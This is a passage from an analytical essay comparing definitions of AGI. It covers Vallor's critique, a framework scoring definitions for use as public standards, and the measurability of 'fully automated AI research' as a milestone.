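Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, would go furthest. In a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, she calls general intelligence "an outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real". She compares it to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, and to the aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Scientists abandoned both concepts, rather than refining them, when they found better explanations.

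Vallor repeated the comparison in a 2026 talk at the Santa Fe Institute, urging scientists to help push the concept of AGI out of research and policy so that leaders would ask which capabilities people and the planet need but lack, instead of when AGI will arrive. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports a similar proposal, published in *Science*, that researchers stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human.

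The comparison with phlogiston is strongest against the idea that a single hidden ingredient makes people intelligent and that a machine needs the same one. Even against that idea, Vallor's wording goes further than the evidence supports. Scores on different tests correlate, both among people and among AI systems, and nobody has shown that a common ability plays no part. Oxygen replaced phlogiston as a specific alternative that explained why metals gain weight when they burn, but a list of separate abilities doesn't by itself explain why test scores rise together.

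4gravitons agrees with much of this but replies that AGI makes sense as a product. People know roughly what a word processor is, even though there is no scientific theory of word processing, and word processors changed what secretaries do without taking over all their work. AGI could similarly be a machine that can do enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

This answers Vallor's objection to the word, since a product doesn't need to correspond to a natural kind. But people recognise word processors because they have used them for decades and the products all do much the same things. If a firm stops hiring translators but still hires lawyers, 4gravitons gives it no way to decide whether its software is AGI.

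### Judging the definitions

Most of these remedies leave open who gets to decide. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* addresses this with DAF-AGI, a framework that assesses existing definitions of AGI rather than offering its own. It assesses how well they would work as public standards, which competent people who disagree could still apply and reach the same verdict.

The framework rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria. Can independent people turn it into a test? Does it set a required breadth that nobody can change after seeing the results? Does it specify whether the system must act autonomously? Does it specify what the system is compared with, such as a group of people? Do results remain comparable when someone revises the test?

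Aguilera Briones sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement and scores one example of each kind. The last column applies each one to an invented claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, with suitable tasks |
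| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Can't tell |
| Levels of capability (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Nothing; rejects a single definition | Low | – | – | – | – | Declines to answer |

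The claim holds only under the lowest-rated definition. That definition borrows the "well-educated adult" from Hendrycks and colleagues, but it requires only success on many tasks, while they require that adult's level in every domain. Aguilera Briones concludes not that the claim is false but that nobody can judge it until its supporters say which standard they mean.

A separate, unscored audit records who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. For the charter, the audit finds that a company with a stake in the verdict wrote the definition, nobody has the job of certifying success, and there is no appeal. These findings give the public a reason to want an outside check, but they don't make the definition false, just as a car maker's safety standard isn't wrong merely because the car maker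 wrote it. The preprint's particular concern is countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere and cannot contest them.

The audit is the framework's best feature. Gallie's championship could never end because it had no judges, but a society that attaches money or legal duties to a contested word has to appoint someone to decide whether the word applies.

The framework's main weakness is that one person chose the definitions, wrote the rules and gave all the marks, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges. Another scorer could easily disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues' "high" for testing could be "partial", because they let each grader choose the tests. Chollet's "high" for comparison could also be "partial", because the human standard on ARC-AGI-2 could be either the average score or the fact that at least two people solved every puzzle. With those two changes, the definitions in the third,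 fourth and fifth rows would have two high marks each, and the last two would no longer lead.

Several people could easily test the framework by independently scoring the same 25 cells (five definitions on five criteria). Two people choosing at random among three marks would agree on about eight cells, so people using the framework would need to agree on many more.

The verdicts also rely on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The "no" under Chollet's definition was based on a best competition score of 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and it would need to be reconsidered given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

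### Would "automated AI research" be any clearer?

Fully automated AI research is the most promising of Toner's milestones, because it limits the task distribution *D* to one kind of work and comes with a reason why that work matters. It also seems to avoid the choice of a reference population, since the test can be whether people are still needed rather than whether the system is better than they are.

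The milestone must include some level of performance, such as progress at least as fast as before, because a laboratory could dismiss all its researchers and let its models continue the work badly. That comparison needs a baseline, and researchers who already use AI assistants set a higher one than researchers without them. The laboratory also has to decide what counts as research. Writing code and running experiments clearly count, but it is less clear whether choosing the questions and persuading the board to buy more chips do.

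The forecast depends heavily on the word "fully". Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest one step after another at their usual speed. Research then becomes 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast. With 90 per cent automated it is ten times as fast, and with 99 per cent, 100 times. At 100 per cent, people no longer limit the speed, though chips and electricity still do. A dispute about whether an hour of human approval counts as research could therefore greatly change the forecast.

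The milestone is still easier to handle than AGI, because people who use the term mostly care about the speed of progress, which a laboratory could measure. For three months, it could randomly assign half of its projects to AI systems working alone and the other half to mixed teams of people and AI systems, then compare the results. Critics could dispute the scoring, but that question is much narrower than what intelligence means.

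The laboratory would also be judging itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds this problem in the thresholds that companies already use for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic publishes risk reports and a record of changes to its policy, and says it wants independent review, but it still certifies its own results. For automated research, an outside examiner would need records of who did what on each project, which are among the records AI companies guard most closely.
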